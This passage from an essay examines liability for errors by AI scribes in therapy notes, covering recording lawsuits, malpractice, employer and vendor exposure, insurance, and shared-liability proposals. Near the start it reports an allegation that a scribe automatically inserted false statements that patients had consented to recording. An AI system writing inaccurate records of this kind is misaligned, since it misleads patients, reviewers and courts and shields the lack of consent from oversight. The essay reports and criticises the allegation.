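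The complaint alleges that Abridge inserted such statements automatically and that the audio went to the company's servers, where employees could review it. According to the lawsuit, when Saucedo contacted Sharp, it apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file might stay on those servers for about a month.

He filed the suit in late November 2025 as a proposed class action. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that he wants damages and an amendment to his medical record. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, and it cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation, according to the news site ArcaMax. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million, but a court would have to allow the class action and find that the violations occurred. Sharp says that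 patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it can't comment on pending litigation. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported since.

If Saucedo is right, the consent line is a different kind of error from those in K.'s draft. A scribe can mishear "most days", but an automatic sentence about consent doesn't depend on what the patient said. The transcript may not help a reviewer check it, since clinicians should ask for consent before recording. Only the clinician knows whether they asked, and the false sentence protects them, because a clinic would first produce the signed note to show that the patient agreed. In Illinois, where the law requires written consent, a therapist can check the line against the signed form.

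### What courts have decided so far

No American court appears to have ruled on who pays when an AI scribe's error injures someone. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported in September that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Parties often settle malpractice claims privately.

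Almost all the known lawsuits concern recording. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* and the National Law Review's *AI in the Exam Room* and *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describe three more suits like Saucedo's. Courts have ruled in two other cases, one about an AI meeting assistant (National Law Review, *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*) and one about AI on telephone calls (Thomas, 2026, *When AI Answers The Phone*).

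| Defendant | Main claim | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp HealthCare | Recording without consent; false consent statements | Allegations, filed November 2025 |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare | Recording without consent | Allegations, filed April 2026 |
| Allegheny Health Network | Patients knew of the AI tool but not that a vendor received and could keep their conversations | Allegations |
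| Dayton Children's Hospital | Recording children's visits without meaningful notice | Allegations, filed November 2026 |
| Otter.ai | Its meeting assistant recorded people without everyone's consent | Wiretap claims may proceed, August 2026 |
| Heartland Dental and RingCentral | AI listened to dental patients' calls | Dismissed January 2026; amended complaint filed in February |

The last two rulings seem to conflict. Otter argued that it was merely the meeting host's recording tool. The judge disagreed because, on the facts alleged, the company also kept conversations to train its own models. In the dental case, the judge accepted that listening was a core part of RingCentral's telephone service and therefore fell within an exception for ordinary business. In an amended complaint, the patient now alleges that the AI was an optional extra and that RingCentral trained its models on the calls.

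A scribe vendor that trains on therapy sessions is therefore more exposed to these claims than one that produces a note and deletes the source. But neither ruling is a final judgment on the facts, and neither helps a client whose note is wrong.

### The clinician's exposure

A client can complain to the therapist's licensing board without showing that the error hurt anyone. Boards enforce professional standards, including accurate record-keeping, and their sanctions generally range from a reprimand to the loss of a licence. A board that found the same invented exercise in fifty signed notes would probably ask whether the therapist had checked them before signing.

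Malpractice is harder to prove. K. would have to show that her therapist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful therapist, and injured her by doing so. The entry "denies suicidal ideation" causes no injury by itself, so K. would need evidence that a later clinician relied on it, would otherwise have acted differently, and could have prevented the harm. The defence would reply that any competent clinician asks about suicide afresh.

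Brady's experts say that clinicians are responsible for mistakes in their notes whether or not they used AI, so "the software wrote it" is unlikely to work as a defence. The standard for careful review is still unsettled. Courts usually look at what competent members of the profession do, and treat published guidance as evidence of that. A therapist who can show a consistent review routine would be in a better position than one who can show only a signature.

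### The employer's exposure

If K.'s therapist is an employee, the employer is normally also liable for the therapist's negligence in the course of the job. Many therapists on online platforms are independent contractors, and a platform will usually argue that this rule doesn't apply to contractors.

An employer can also be negligent in its own right, for example by choosing a scribe without testing it or by leaving no time for review. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Kaiser Permanente therapist who supported California's vetoed bill, describes the second situation in El Observador's *Your Medical Provider Might Be Recording Your Mental Health Care Visits* (2026). As a union steward, she represents colleagues under investigation for late notes, and she says managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to avoid further discipline, which she calls coercive. She also says Kaiser's leaders refused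 to show her how they had vetted the software and told her that vetting was their technology experts' job.

Marcucci-Morris sits on a bargaining committee, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, it would be awkward for Kaiser to blame a hurried therapist for an error, because Kaiser would have set the caseload, picked the scribe and withheld information that a careful reviewer might want.

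### The vendor's exposure

American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts have not settled whether software is a "product." In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a design-defect claim proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after a teenager's death. The teenager used the app directly, whereas an AI scribe's output passes through a professional. Drug makers can generally satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, and a scribe vendor would probably ask for similar treatment.

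A new EU directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A client in Dublin whose condition worsened because of a defective AI scribe could claim against its maker without proving carelessness, though she would still need to show that the defect caused the harm. The courts may have to decide whether an error that a therapist should have caught counts as a defect.

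The contract matters more than any of this in dividing liability between therapist and vendor. Business software terms commonly disclaim accuracy, make the customer responsible for checking the output, and cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees from the past twelve months. At the prices NPR found, $19 to $99 a month, such a cap would be between $228 and $1,188. Vendors may agree to cover the customer's losses (an indemnity) for claims such as copyright infringement, but indemnities for clinical errors seem to be rare, and some contracts make the customer indemnify the vendor. A hospital can negotiate these terms, but a therapist in solo practice accepts them as written. K. never agreed to them, so the cap wouldn't limit a claim she herself brought against the vendor.

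### The insurer's part

A therapist's professional liability insurance typically pays for a defence and any damages if a client sues for negligence. Many policies also cover part of the cost of responding to a licensing board. Policies usually exclude fines, such as the Illinois penalty, and may exclude recording without consent because it looks more like a deliberate act than a mistake.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Those policies cover accidents such as a client's fall in the waiting room, so the exclusions don't directly affect claims over clinical mistakes. Still, a therapist who uses an AI scribe should ask their professional liability insurer in writing whether their policy has a similar exclusion.

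An insurer that pays a claim can try to recover the money from whoever else was at fault. It generally inherits the therapist's legal position, including the contract with the vendor. An insurer that paid $200,000 for an error the scribe introduced might therefore recover at most $1,188.

### Should the clinician answer alone?

There are good reasons to hold the therapist responsible. K.'s therapist heard "Sunday, a bit" and can correct the denial in under a minute. If the vendor paid for every error, a tired therapist would have less reason to make that correction. K. also benefits from being able to complain to one person who knows her. A vendor that feared lawsuits over missed suicide risk might put a warning into every note, and readers would soon stop noticing it. Illinois's rule that the professional keeps "full responsibility" at least prevents everyone involved from blaming someone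 else.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the danger of such arrangements the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. The official account of the London case fits her description closely, because it explained the error by the summariser's slip and treated the invented hospital as a background detail.

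Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that British clinicians could become "liability sinks" who absorb the legal consequences of AI systems they didn't design. The Medical Protection Society took up this concern in June 2026 in *Closing the AI Liability Gap*, arguing that injured patients will mostly sue clinicians or the NHS because British law doesn't clearly treat AI as a product. The society defends doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in spreading the cost, but its description of the law doesn't depend on that interest.

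Therapists and vendors differ mainly in what they control. Elsayed observes that clinicians are legally responsible for accuracy, while vendors control design, updates and data handling. Biro and colleagues add that a wrong note may come from the model, an interface that hampers review, or poor audio, and that models can get worse over time. A therapist can't inspect these causes by reading the draft. Blaming reviewers also improves their work only if more effort would help them find the error, and physicians in experiments missed most of the planted errors. A vendor with 10,000 therapists, each seeing 25 clients a week, can improve 250,000 drafts a week with one update.

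The criticism applies more to a Kaiser employee who faces discipline over late notes than to a therapist in private practice who chose the AI scribe and can cancel it, so a rule that treats them the same way is hard to defend.

### Shared liability, vendor reports and time to review

Shared liability would divide the cost according to who could have prevented the error. Most American states already let juries split fault between defendants, so the main obstacles are contracts and uncertainty about whether software is legally a product. Therapists would still have a reason to check for errors, because they would pay for their own share.

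Each party's share of responsibility is difficult to work out. For the line about K.'s drinking, a jury would want to know whether the software mislabelled a speaker, whether the microphone was too far away, and whether the therapist read the sentence. If the vendor deleted the audio and the transcript, nobody can answer the first two questions. One remedy would be to presume that an invented statement came from the software unless the vendor can show otherwise. That would give vendors a reason to keep evidence, though it would reduce privacy somewhat.

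Requiring vendors to report known faults avoids most of these disputes. Elsayed recommends an easy way for clinicians to flag errors to vendors, and contracts that settle audit rights and the response to incidents. Biro and colleagues want health organisations to track which version of the software they are using. With both in place, if a vendor learned that its May update turned hedged answers into denials, it could tell every therapist who had signed notes produced with that version. Those therapists could then search for "denies suicidal ideation" and add corrections. No therapist could discover such a pattern alone, and the duty to report would not make therapists check less carefully. This arrangement would depend on therapists noticing and reporting enough errors, so vendors would also have to test their own updates.

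Employers should give therapists protected time to review notes. Elsayed proposes that organisations define a minimum review before signing, but this standard would only make therapists easier to blame if they had no time to meet it. At a generous five minutes a note, reviewing eight sessions takes 40 minutes a day, which is most of another client's appointment. An employer that schedules an extra client in that time is deciding how carefully its staff will review, and should share liability for the errors they miss.
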